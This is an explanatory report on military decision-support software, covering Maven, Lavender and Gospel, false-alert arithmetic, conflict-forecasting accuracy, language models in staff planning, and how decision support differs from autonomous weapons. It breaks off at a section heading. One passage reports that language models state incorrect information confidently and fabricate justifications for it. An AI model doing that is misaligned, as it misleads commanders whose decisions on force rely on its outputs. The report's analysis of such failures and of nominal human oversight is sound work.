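# Military decision-support AI and strategic judgement

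## Military command and the software that informs it

A military decision-support system is software that gives people analyses, predictions or recommendations to inform their decisions. Armed forces use such systems to search drone video for vehicles, combine reports from many sensors on one map, estimate what an enemy will do next, and set out plans for a commander to choose from. People keep the formal authority to act, whereas an autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Public debate has mostly concerned autonomous weapons, although decision-support software is used far more widely. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) describes decision support as central to most modern militaries, from intelligence and campaign planning to logistics and administration.

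### Levels of war, the targeting cycle and Boyd's loop

Officers sort their decisions by three levels of war. Tactical decisions concern single engagements, operational decisions concern campaigns, and strategic decisions concern the war's political purpose. Strategic judgement means deciding what political ends to pursue by force or the threat of force, how much to sacrifice and risk for them, and when to stop.

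A single strike can raise a different question at each level of command. Suppose a drone films forty covered trucks at night, about to cross a bridge between the enemy's territory and a neighbouring state that has so far stayed out of the war. The battalion that owns the drone wants to know how to hit the trucks. The headquarters running the campaign wants to know whether closing the bridge would cut off supplies to the enemy's front or only push the traffic on to another road. The government has to ask whether the strike would bring the neighbour into the war, and whether the aim of the war is worth that.

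Much of the software discussed here serves targeting, which means applying weapons or other capabilities to people or objects to produce an effect a commander wants. Staff find a possible target, identify and analyse it, track it, vet it against the law and the rules of engagement, and seek approval. After the strike, they assess the damage, which starts the next cycle. Most of this is desk work. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), a review of what was publicly known by September 2024, cites an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting.

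John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described military decision-making as a loop with four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. In the case of the trucks, observing means collecting the drone video, a radio intercept and a satellite image from the previous afternoon. To orient themselves, analysts compare the convoy with earlier ones, check the bridge against a list of protected sites, and conclude that the trucks probably carry ammunition, though two of the vehicles might be buses. The commander then decides whether to use artillery now, use aircraft in an hour, or let the convoy go to see where it unloads. Acting means giving the order and carrying it out, and the drone's next pass over the road begins the loop again.

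Software can be used at each of these steps. According to Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) in *Stop Saying "AI"*, it contributes most to the first two, where it parses raw intelligence and combines scattered data into a coherent picture. In the third, it can generate, evaluate and rank courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff presents to its commander. Militaries adopt it largely because they want to complete the loop faster than the enemy does.

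### From decision trees to language models

People have long wanted such help. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, recount how Croesus asked the oracles whether to march against the Persians and was told that he would destroy a great empire if he did. He marched and brought about the destruction of his own empire.

Computerised decision support dates from the 1970s. Early systems relied on decision trees, which are branching sequences of if-then questions. Developers gradually built more expert knowledge into the branches. These rule-based systems always give the same output for the same input. They might calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, or help an air-defence crew pick out objects in the sky. Anyone who doubts an answer can trace the rules that produced it.

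Operations researchers built mathematical models of combat, some of a single weapon's lethality and some of whole campaigns. The weapon models could rely on physics, but the campaign models had to rely at least partly on statistical inference about how people fight. Probasco and colleagues point to research showing that few tactical or operational models without a basis in physics have ever been adequately validated. Commanders still received such models as aids to thinking, so well before AI, headquarters already had forecasts that looked more reliable than they were.

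With machine learning, developers stopped writing rules for these systems by hand and instead had programs fit patterns in large volumes of data. The method was attractive because it could handle so much data. By 2019 US drones in the Middle East had recorded more than four million hours of video, and people had been reviewing such footage by eye. An early and contested use was Skynet, a US National Security Agency programme known from documents that *The Intercept* published in 2015. It reportedly processed phone records from Pakistan and scored people by how closely their travel and contacts resembled those of terrorist couriers. The scores reportedly fed into drone strikes, though probably as one input among several. Learned patterns are also less transparent than hand-written rules, because even specialists often find it hard to follow how the system gets from input to output.

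Large language models, trained on very broad collections of text, arrived next. By 2024 companies such as Palantir and Scale AI were advertising assistants that an officer could question in plain English. Probasco and colleagues worried about the scope of these assistants. A tool that works out which ground a sniper can see from a given spot has one task, so engineers can test it. An all-purpose "battle buddy" that analyses intelligence, proposes plans and passes commands to a drone has no such limit, and its users will push it into work nobody has tested it for. Probasco and colleagues were writing about demonstrations, but within two years language models were part of the US military's main targeting platform, which makes the concern about scope more important now.

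### What the best-documented systems do

Knowledge of these systems is uneven. Much of it comes from officials and contractors, who have reasons to praise the product, and much of the rest comes from journalists, who often rely on unnamed sources. Hardly anyone outside the government and the companies involved can check either group's claims.

The best-known military decision-support system is the US Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Department of Defense started in April 2017 to find objects in drone video. By the end of that year, the project was supporting operations against the Islamic State. Google left the project after its employees protested in 2018, and Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main industrial partner. The fullest public account of the platform is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and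 International Studies (CSIS). It draws on Palantir's documentation, on public demonstrations, and on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

Users see a map that combines many feeds. The version at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models put a yellow box round a possible target, and blue boxes mark places that forces must not strike. Within the program, a user can select a target, see a ranked list of the aircraft or other assets that could hit it, compare them by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. Officials insist that people check the detections and make the decisions, and they credit the system with large savings in time and staff. CSIS accepts that targeting becomes faster with no loss of rigour or judgement, but it infers this largely from what the interface allows. Users can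 validate a machine's label with a click, but this does not show how carefully they do it under pressure.

*Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that the plan in May 2024 was for Maven to have thousands of users at five combatant commands. In September 2026 James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said that it had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by then, with the war against Iran taking place in between (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every echelon in October, and the Coast Guard has since included Maven in its force plan (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). Maven's uses have also grown from intelligence into the disposition of forces, simulation, logistics, readiness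 and budgeting, according to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, quoted in *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). The user counts don't measure how much people rely on the program, since some may open it only once a month.

The first language model in Maven was Anthropic's Claude. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the government's imagery agency, told Manson that such models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action, and can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). By then,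 officials were saying that Maven had moved to other suppliers months earlier and that its users now worked with OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The whole department had stopped using Anthropic's tools by early October, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

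Official and press accounts of Israel's systems differ. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. It predates the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. Press reports on the fighting of May 2021 describe military intelligence staff using its recommendations to prepare targets for the air force. Lavender, according to *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, whose reporters interviewed unnamed Israeli military sources, processes surveillance data on Gaza's 2.3 million inhabitants and scores individuals from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Developers trained it on the known characteristics of members, and it looks for similar characteristics in others.

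The Israeli army acknowledges using AI tools to help identify targets. In June 2024 it said that Lavender and a second system help analysts cross-reference existing intelligence, and that human analysts always make the identification. The sharpest dispute is over how closely officers reviewed Lavender's output before a strike. Nadibaidze and colleagues compared the two conflicting accounts but could not verify either.

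From what outsiders can tell, Ukraine's Delta is closer to a shared live map than to a system that generates targets. The Ministry of Defence created it with NATO partners to manage the battlefield and plan operations, and the government formally introduced it into the armed forces in February 2023. Commanders reportedly combine its maps with other intelligence to decide where and how to attack. In September 2024, it was still unclear to Nadibaidze and colleagues how often units used Delta and with what results. It is also uncertain how much AI some Ukrainian tools contain. Experts have called GIS Arta, a system for sharing enemy positions with artillery, "traditional software". Software without machine learning can also change how an army fights, so not every effect of these tools can be credited to AI.

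### From the battlefield to strategic judgement

None of these systems decides whether to begin or end a war. Nadibaidze and colleagues found mostly tactical and operational examples. They listed possible strategic uses, such as early warning, simulation and the analysis of courses of action, but found few details of actual ones. Strategic uses have since become harder to distinguish from tactical and operational ones. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reported on an official message to the Marine Corps that describes Maven as integrating "strategic, operational, and tactical data". That phrase describes the data that goes into the platform and is not evidence that any leader has used it to decide a war's aims.

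Some governments would like to go further. A Russian statement reproduced by Probasco and colleagues foresees AI changing how people perceive the costs and benefits of action, and even "eliminating uncertainty" in the assessment of a situation. Probasco and colleagues counter that enough tosses of a coin will establish that the odds are even, but won't reveal how the next toss will land.

The more immediate question is whether tools built to find and strike targets can alter strategic judgement even when nobody asks them for strategic advice. Nadibaidze and colleagues adopt the phrase "cascading effect" for the way a system's output on a lesser matter can shape later decisions about force. Wood and colleagues list harm to strategic thinking among the concerns that researchers have raised. Such tools could affect judgement in at least three ways, by changing what leaders see, how long they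 have to decide, and which options look available to them. Each of these changes could improve judgement or damage it.

Ministers see summaries of reports based on detections, rather than the drone video itself, and each stage leaves something out. An analyst may suspect that two vehicles in a convoy are buses, but that doubt may be gone by the time the summary reads "convoy, forty military vehicles". Staffs working on paper lost details in the same way, but many more desks now depend on a single platform. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), Stanley says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data, and Palantir promises in its documents that all users will see the same live view. When everyone shares one map, staffs no longer argue over whose is right, and they lose some of the chances to notice errors in it.

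If staff finish the analysis in minutes instead of hours, a government might use the time saved to think. But the faster force may instead request approval sooner and expect answers just as quickly, especially if the enemy has sped up too. The convoy will be off the bridge in ten minutes, but that deadline does not make it easier to judge whether the neighbour would enter the war. At the conference where Mazol gave his figures, Stanley said that the department was very good at tactical uses of data but had in the past underestimated how long its wars would last. Faster tactical analysis does little to correct such underestimates.

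Finally, the software can influence judgement through the options it presents, because people mostly choose among the plans they are shown. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, the user compares strike assets by time, distance and fuel. Those criteria are sensible for picking an aircraft, but they leave out the neighbouring state. Somebody in the room would have to propose warning its government or letting the trucks go. A language model could in principle add such options to the list. The tasks Batir described, interpreting an adversary's intent and developing courses of action, are already much closer to strategy than drawing boxes round trucks.

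## How filtering, aggregating and predicting shape what a commander sees

Commanders seldom look at raw data. Staff and software first filter it, choosing which items a human will see, and aggregate it, combining reports from several sources into one picture, score or summary. They usually make predictions as well, which here means inferring missing information about the present or the future from available data. A program that labels a blurred shape "truck" is making a prediction. All these steps depend on choices that people made earlier, which the finished map rarely shows.

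### From an image to a recommendation

The forty trucks on the bridge enter the system when a detection model draws boxes around them. People first had to mark trucks in a large stock of older images, and developers had to fit the model to those marks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned the researcher Arthur Holland Michel to write *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report on such tools. It explains that a system of this kind classifies an object as a missile according to how well it matches the objects labelled "missile" in its training data. The list of labels therefore limits what anyone can find with it. If the list contains "military truck" and "car" but no "bus", a bus on the bridge will appear as one of those two or not at all.

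Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the US government's imagery agency, writes in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that labels for harmless objects often matter as much as labels for targets. Pierson adds that targeting needs finer labels than ordinary analysis. An analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, but the difference between a T-72 and a T-90 can matter for the law and for escalation. Fine labels also go out of date because the enemy modifies vehicles and tries to deceive. Secrecy rules often keep developers from getting the new images they need to retrain the model.

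Each box comes with a confidence score, say 0.85. This means an 85 per cent chance that the object is a military truck only if developers have compared the scores with the truth in conditions like those over the bridge. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Pierson finds little doctrine on how staff should handle confidence scores or how later reports should convey the uncertainty, and objects scored 0.55 and 0.99 can end up as identical icons.

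Someone also has to choose a cut-off, the score below which a detection does not appear. A low cut-off puts more real targets on the screen but also more farm lorries mistaken for targets, and a high one removes some of both. Mathematics can describe this trade-off, but choosing the right setting also requires a judgement about how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

Next the software matches the detections with other material. Wood and colleagues describe Palantir's MetaConstellation, in which image models track vehicles and structures, other models search text for hostile actors and places, and users define conditions that trigger an alert. To match reports, the software needs rules for how close in time and place two reports must be to count as one object, and weights for how much to trust each source. The software may attach an intercept about one convoy to another if the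 rules are loose, and a single convoy can appear on the map as three if they are strict.

The software can also infer things that no sensor recorded. Holland Michel mentions predicting a convoy's destination from its size, direction and speed, and estimating whether someone is an enemy fighter partly from that person's social connections. Designers have to choose which observable data to use as a proxy for the unrecorded fact, and better sensors won't correct a poor choice. Relying on social connections, for example, could make a fighter's doctor or landlord look like a fighter. Early mistakes also spread to later estimates, which the ICRC report calls a cascading error. If the map shows a clinic in the wrong place, every later estimate of the danger to the clinic will be wrong too.

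The system then ranks the detections, which requires somebody to decide what to maximise. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, says that forces currently use targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The same detections would be ranked differently if the designers gave more weight to civilian risk, or to the chance that the target will still be there tomorrow. Anything the database does not record has no effect on the ranking.

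In an example from the ICRC, the final output a commander might read identifies a vehicle as an enemy battle tank and a threat, with 85 per cent confidence, and recommends long-range artillery. This combines four separate claims: the vehicle is a tank, it belongs to the enemy, it is dangerous, and artillery is the best response. Testers can check the first claim against labelled pictures. The other three depend on different evidence, but the single figure of 85 per cent makes all four look equally well supported.

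*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts an early case from Syria, the 2019 raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that the human watchers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, who said that they were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his account and never released the results of a second review. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection could not establish who was inside.

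### Why most alerts can be false

Rare targets make this worse. Suppose a region contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers, and a detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of the launchers and 95 per cent of the other vehicles. It flags 95 launchers, but it also flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900 vehicles, producing 495 false alarms. Of the 590 alerts, 95 are correct, or 16 per cent.

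Harmless vehicles are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alerts than correct ones, although the detector is working properly. The mix of vehicles also varies from place to place. In a quieter region with ten launchers among 10,000 vehicles, fewer than 2 per cent of the same detector's alerts would be right. A manufacturer's claim of 95 per cent accuracy can therefore be true and still badly mislead a commander. A stricter cut-off raises the share of alerts that are right but misses more launchers. If it flagged 80 launchers and 99 other vehicles, 45 per cent of the alerts would be right, but 20 launchers would not be flagged.

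A second source can make alerts much more reliable. Suppose staff act only on vehicles that a radar also flags, and that the radar is as accurate as the first detector and errs independently of it. The radar confirms about 90 of the 95 launchers but only about 25 of the 495 false alarms, so about 78 per cent of the remaining alerts are correct. However, this check raises the number of missed launchers from five to about ten.

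That gain depends entirely on the two sources being independent. Suppose the second source is an allied headquarters that received the same drone's detections and passed them on under its own heading. It will "confirm" all 590 alerts, and still only 16 per cent of them will be right. Real sources are often only partly independent, because a lorry under a camouflage net may confuse two different sensors.

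| Second source | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Independent, equally accurate | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| Repeats half of the false alarms | 90 | 248 | 27% |
| Repeats the first source entirely | 95 | 495 | 16% |

On a combined map, the last three rows can each appear as an icon with two sources behind it, so an analyst has to know where each report came from to tell them apart. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026) describes software for the Brazilian armed forces that would compare radar detections, signal intercepts and intelligence reports, estimate how likely and how severe a threat is, and show the operator the chain of evidence behind the estimate. The system is still a proposal, and the chain of evidence would help only if someone traced it back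 far enough to notice that two links are the same intercept.

### What staffs miss without the software

The same arithmetic also supports using the tools. A team with time to check 590 vehicles can expect to find about six launchers if it picks at random from the 10,000, but it will find 95 if it works through the detector's alerts. Experienced analysts don't pick at random, so the real gain is smaller, but working from the alerts can still be far better than working without them, even when most are false.

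Staffs without software also filter, mainly by leaving most of the material unwatched. Pierson writes that sensors now produce more imagery in a day than the whole Cold War effort processed in a year. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* notes that labelling and sorting images by hand leads to burnout and errors from fatigue. It reports that Maven's first algorithm was about 80 per cent accurate a week into its combat trials in late 2017, though this figure is too old to be much of a guide to today's models. In a 2026 exercise, the US Army's V Corps used Maven as a "digital spotter" for thousands of hours of video, according to *The Brain of the Battlefield*, an article from DVIDS, the US military's media service.

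Pierson wants to go further and have machines do the first search by default, with staff required to justify any manual scanning. The proposal follows radiology, where software can search an image for tumours while doctors remain responsible for the diagnosis. Pierson is arguing for faster adoption and gives no error rates from operations, so the paper does not establish how well the arrangement works in war. Still, a machine's search is easier to test than an analyst's. Nobody records it when an analyst skips a village because nothing ever happens there, but the software's cut-off is written down, so testers can run the same images with a different cut-off and count what changes.

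### Classifying, forecasting and guessing intentions

Vendors and officers use the word "prediction" for tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. For the convoy, one task is to classify what is on the bridge now. Another is to forecast an event, such as an attack along that road within the month. A third is to infer what the enemy government intends, such as whether it wants to draw the neighbouring state into the war.

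Classification has the most data and the best feedback. Developers can collect many thousands of pictures of trucks, and a second look from a lower altitude will often show whether the label was right. The enemy can use paint and decoys, but a decoy that fools one sensor may not fool another kind.

Forecasters have much less to learn from. A companion report to the work of Probasco and colleagues, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that data about combat and war are scarce. Feedback also arrives late and is hard to interpret. If a warning leads a garrison to reinforce the road and no attack comes, the warning may have been false or it may have worked. Forecasters are also easier to deceive, since an army can hide its preparations or stage fake ones. Weather is easier to forecast because it follows physical laws and is widely measured, yet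 Probasco and colleagues note that weather forecasts are reliable for only about a week.

Intentions are even harder to predict, because no sensor records them. Nobody has thousands of correctly labelled examples of what rival leaders privately wanted, and the truth may emerge only when archives open, if at all. Leaders have strong reasons to mislead adversaries about their intentions. They may also be undecided, or change their minds in response to the other side's actions. Holland Michel reports that developers hope to predict intent from indirect signs, and that scientists broadly agree that one such technique, emotion recognition, can be inaccurate. A system's good record at finding vehicles is therefore no evidence that it can tell what a government intends, even if both outputs appear in the same window with the same kind of score.

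### How well a tested forecasting system does

Armed forces publish little about the accuracy of their own warning systems. The best open evidence concerns a civilian one, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which estimates where armed conflict will kill people. Its researchers divided Africa into squares half a degree on each side. They built their models on data up to the end of 2014, forecast each of the 36 months from January 2015 to December 2017, and compared the forecasts with the violence recorded.

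*The Currents of Conflict* (2025) reports that the best version of VIEWS scored 0.948 on one common measure, the area under the curve. This means that a randomly chosen square-month with violence will have a higher risk score than a randomly chosen one without it about 95 per cent of the time. On a second measure, average precision, the same forecasts scored 0.277. Roughly speaking, an average of 28 per cent of the warnings are right as the cut-off moves from strict to lax. The scores differ for the same reason as in the launcher example: violence is so rare at this scale that even a good ranking produces many false alarms. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, by Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), reports that fewer than 0.4 per cent of square-months in data for Africa and the Middle East contain any violence. Random guessing would earn an average precision of about that size, so 0.277 is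 impressive by comparison.

*The Currents of Conflict* also tests a model that uses only past patterns of violence, and its average precision of 0.270 is close to the full system's. To map predicted conflict, the paper uses a cut-off of 0.06, chosen because it produced about as many conflict squares as the last month of the training data contained. A square with a six per cent risk therefore appears on the map as a predicted conflict. The map did fairly well for the first three months of 2015 but much worse in April, when the fighting no longer followed past patterns. Nigerian forces had begun an offensive against Boko Haram in February, which reduced the fighting in the north-east, while violence spread in Mali and along the border between Sudan and South Sudan.

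More recent results are mixed. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) reports that for the Kenya-Somalia border in the first half of 2023, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 squares, and this happened in 7. The forecast looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. The example was chosen to showcase a rival model, which predicted 8 squares, so it illustrates a type of error but not how often it occurs.

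The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) arranged a stricter test, in which teams at 13 institutions submitted forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 in advance. PRIO announced that in February 2025 a benchmark called Conflictology, which relies on the record of past conflict, was ahead of all of them. Mittermaier and colleagues, at the Bundeswehr's university in Munich, were among the closest challengers at the local level. In retrospective tests covering 2018 to 2023, they did consistently beat benchmarks of this kind up to a year ahead. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) finds that both VIEWS and a newer model clearly beat a forecast of no change on most measures. News text also seems to improve forecasts. In *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025), models that process news reports score almost twice as high as a strong baseline one month ahead, with a smaller advantage at three months.

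These systems provide real information, but mostly about places that are already violent. Mittermaier and colleagues conclude that current systems are much better at finding where the risk is than at predicting when fighting will break out, which is often what a government most wants to know. Adding background data doesn't obviously fix this. *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction* (Kushwaha, Oh and colleagues, 2025) combined 22 data sets on income, climate, roads, population and similar factors with 5,659 chains of violent events in Africa. Using the background data to sort the conflicts into types failed to improve predictions of their size and sometimes made them worse. The records of violence also have gaps, because they come largely from news reports and reporters can't reach every area.

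Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi (2025) argue in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* that a single-number forecast leaves out the small chance of a catastrophe. PRIO gives the example of a forecast of ten deaths next month that also carries a small chance of a thousand. An officer who shortens this to "ten deaths expected" reports the average correctly but omits the risk that a minister might have acted on.

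### What language models add, and how they fail

Many staffs now use language models to shorten what they have to read. In *Trust but Verify*, Perry (2026) finds a use for the models at almost every step of the US joint planning process. They can extract tasks and constraints from long orders, propose several courses of action, simulate the enemy's response, fill in the matrix that compares the options and draft the annexes to the final plan. This is a large benefit to a tired staff with four hours to get through nine hundred pages. A summary that covers every document may well leave out less than an officer would miss by reading only a tenth of them. Perry also hopes the models could play devil's advocate and challenge flawed assumptions.

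Two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 are less encouraging. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a planning game in which a team consulted Donovan, a military assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its first plan looked valid but did not account for limited resources, which the players realised after thirty minutes of play. In the other exercise, students wrote policy proposals in response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the students nor the software mentioned Taiwan.

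Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal. GPT-4o was also more than a year old by then, and a newer model might have caught the shortage. They say the model didn't mention Taiwan because such models can only repeat past patterns. That seems doubtful, because any large language model's training text must contain a great deal about China and Taiwan. A simpler explanation is that neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, so nothing in the prompt pointed towards it. If so, the software shared the staff's blind spot because the staff had supplied the framing, which would limit its use as a devil's advocate.

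Mistakes of this sort are hard to spot because the prose is good. When a detection model wrongly puts a box around a cow, anyone looking at the picture can see the mistake, but a false clause in a well-written paragraph sounds like the true ones around it. CSET warns that language models present incorrect information confidently and can fabricate justifications for it. Asking the model to explain itself is therefore a weak check. Perry calls the models' reasoning untraceable, and an explanation written afterwards may not describe how the model reached its answer. A link to the original intercept is a better check, provided the link comes from the database and the intercept supports the claim.

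Summaries can also obscure where information came from, which brings back the problem of the repeated source. Suppose a drone unit and an ally each report that the convoy carries ammunition, but both are relying on the same intercept. A summary that turns this into "several sources indicate that the convoy carries ammunition" presents the 16 per cent case as the 78 per cent case. Human staff officers write such sentences too, but a language model can write them for every headquarters every hour, and the next model in the chain may take the summary as its input.

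A final difficulty arises when many staffs use the same model. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted* reports that, in an earlier forecasting competition, the combined forecast of a varied group of models was significantly better than the average individual forecast. Combining forecasts works best when their errors differ and partly cancel out. Three headquarters that put the same documents into the same model are likely to get similar answers with similar gaps. How often this happens in practice is unknown, and the War College exercises did not measure it. But a commander who gets the same assessment from three staffs has some reason to ask how many of them relied on the model.

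## Where decision support ends and an autonomous weapon begins

Decision-support software, even when its assessment is wrong, harms nobody until a person acts on it. An autonomous weapon can cause harm without further human action once someone has switched it on. Much law and policy depends on this distinction, but it can be hard to apply because some systems change from decision support to autonomous weapon when an operator changes a setting. Some of the most consequential uses of software, however, are clearly decision support.

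### Two definitions

The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapon systems that replaced one from 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that an operator watches and can stop still counts as autonomous if it doesn't need the operator's input to fire. The 2012 version said "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new one drops "human". The change makes little difference, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

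The directive also defines a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected. The weapon may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to the target. Only selection is reserved for the operator. The directive defines selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement.

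A specific group means a particular set of targets, such as a certain formation of enemy tanks. A class of target, such as "all tanks of this model", does not qualify. So an officer who sends a missile against the forty trucks on a bridge has selected a target, even if the missile chooses which truck to hit. If the officer sends it to look for any military truck on the road, the missile selects the target and is an autonomous weapon.

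The case is harder if the convoy splits at a junction and other trucks join one half. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, considers the phrase "specific target groups" unclear. A further difficulty arises if a detection model drew the boxes and proposed treating the forty trucks as one group, because the officer has then selected a group that the software put together.

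The directive does not define decision support, and the Department of Defense does not apply the directive to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The directive could therefore cover a ranking program in a missile battery's fire control system but not the same program on a headquarters map.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), is the best source for definitions of the two. It says that an autonomous weapon executes targeting decisions, whereas decision support helps people to make them. It describes decision-support systems as computerised tools that provide information to assist decisions. A tool may describe a situation, predict how it will develop, recommend what to do, or do all three. Once activated, an autonomous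 weapon can identify, select and apply force to targets without human intervention, by comparing what its sensors detect with target profiles that people wrote beforehand. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons, although the US directive leaves them out.

### How the two differ in use

People choose an autonomous weapon's targets only in general terms, by writing a target profile and deciding where and when to switch the weapon on. The weapon then applies that profile to individual objects, such as a particular truck. With decision support, a person also chooses each individual target, at least formally.

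The distinction affects when the last human check takes place. Before activating an autonomous weapon, its user has to judge whether the likely targets are lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. That judgement can go out of date while the weapon is still searching, for instance if a column of refugees enters the search area. The user of decision-support software makes the judgement after the software has finished, so the judgement can be up to date, but it still depends on what the software showed.

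The two also differ in how directly an error leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a military truck, it attacks the bus unless something prevents it. When decision-support software makes the same mistake, somebody has to believe it before the bus is attacked. That is a real safeguard, but its strength depends on how many steps separate the output from the weapon. Blanchard and Bruun mention experimental programmes that link the software directly to fire control, so that it cues a weapon automatically. An estimate of the enemy's ammunition stocks may pass through several offices over several weeks before it influences any strike.

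Decision support is used in more phases of the targeting cycle than autonomous weapons, which work only during the execution of the mission. Blanchard and Bruun find reported uses of decision support in identifying targets, and describe others in execution and damage assessment. They think its use in setting a campaign's overall goals is probably still more an aspiration than a reality, though wargames that use AI may influence those goals indirectly. A faulty estimate can also have wider effects than a faulty missile, because it can go into the briefings of every headquarters up to the cabinet.

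These differences don't always lead to the same classification. Software can be close to the strike and still leave the choice to a person, or be far from any strike and influence a whole war. Four cases show how this affects the line between decision support and an autonomous weapon.

### An air-defence battery in automatic mode

The US Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it independently. The radar, missiles and crew are the same in both. Blanchard and Bruun argue that the Patriot shows that a system's category can depend on its settings, its rules of engagement and how commanders use it, as well as on its design.

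Air defence has long been close to this line. In the late 1950s, the US air-defence network SAGE combined radar reports, tracked aircraft and showed operators which defences could reach them, and the operators then gave the orders. Later, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), SAGE could send updates directly to the firing units, with nobody in between.

In automatic mode the Patriot meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, so its commanders need to know how reliably it tells a missile from an airliner, who may switch the mode on, and for how long. Shooting down a neutral state's aircraft could have serious political consequences, but the way to prevent that is still to improve the battery and the rules for using it.

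Keeping an operator in the decision does not always prevent mistaken attacks. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defense systems shot down two friendly aircraft. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), by Paul Scharre, notes that people were "in the loop" both times but did not understand what the system was doing, partly because of the automation. After the second incident, the US military effectively stopped using the Patriot for the rest of the invasion.

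### A target list approved in seconds per name

Suppose software lists 200 suspected fighters and an officer approves them at twenty seconds each, a pace that press reports have described in Gaza. The officer finishes in a little over an hour. This is formally decision support, because an officer decided on each name. Blanchard and Bruun warn that such a system can become a de facto autonomous weapon if its operator oversees it only nominally and passively approves its recommendations.

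The line between decision support and an autonomous weapon depends mainly on whether anyone along the way had the time and information to discover a mistake. The length of the final review does not settle this. Twenty seconds may be enough for a final signature if two analysts have already spent a day on each name, checking it against sources the software did not use. If the names come straight from the software with a score attached, those twenty seconds are the only review.

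Approval records don't answer it either. An officer who rejects none of the 200 names may have received an excellent list or may not have been reading it. A headquarters could find out by adding some names it knows to be wrong and counting how many the officer removes. (Experiments on whether people defer to such systems are a separate matter.)

Even a badly reviewed target list differs from an autonomous weapon because it names individuals before anyone attacks them, so a superior can question a name or suspend the whole process. The line is blurred here because these opportunities exist formally but may not exist in practice.

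### A commander who picks among three machine-written plans

Suppose a language model writes three courses of action for dealing with the convoys: destroy the bridge with aircraft, shell the road beyond it, or attack the depot where the trucks unload. The commander has all afternoon to decide. After reading all three and questioning the staff, the commander chooses the depot, so no machine has selected a target without a person's involvement.

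Before the attack, lawyers and targeting staff will check the depot as they would any other target, and they may be right to approve it. These checks don't assess whether attacking the supply route is a good idea while the neighbouring state is deciding whether to enter the war. All three plans could be lawful, accurate and well reviewed, and still be strategic mistakes. Weapons rules cover the attack that a commander has chosen, but not where the options came from or whether anyone proposed a plan without an attack.

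### A forecast that leads a cabinet to mobilise

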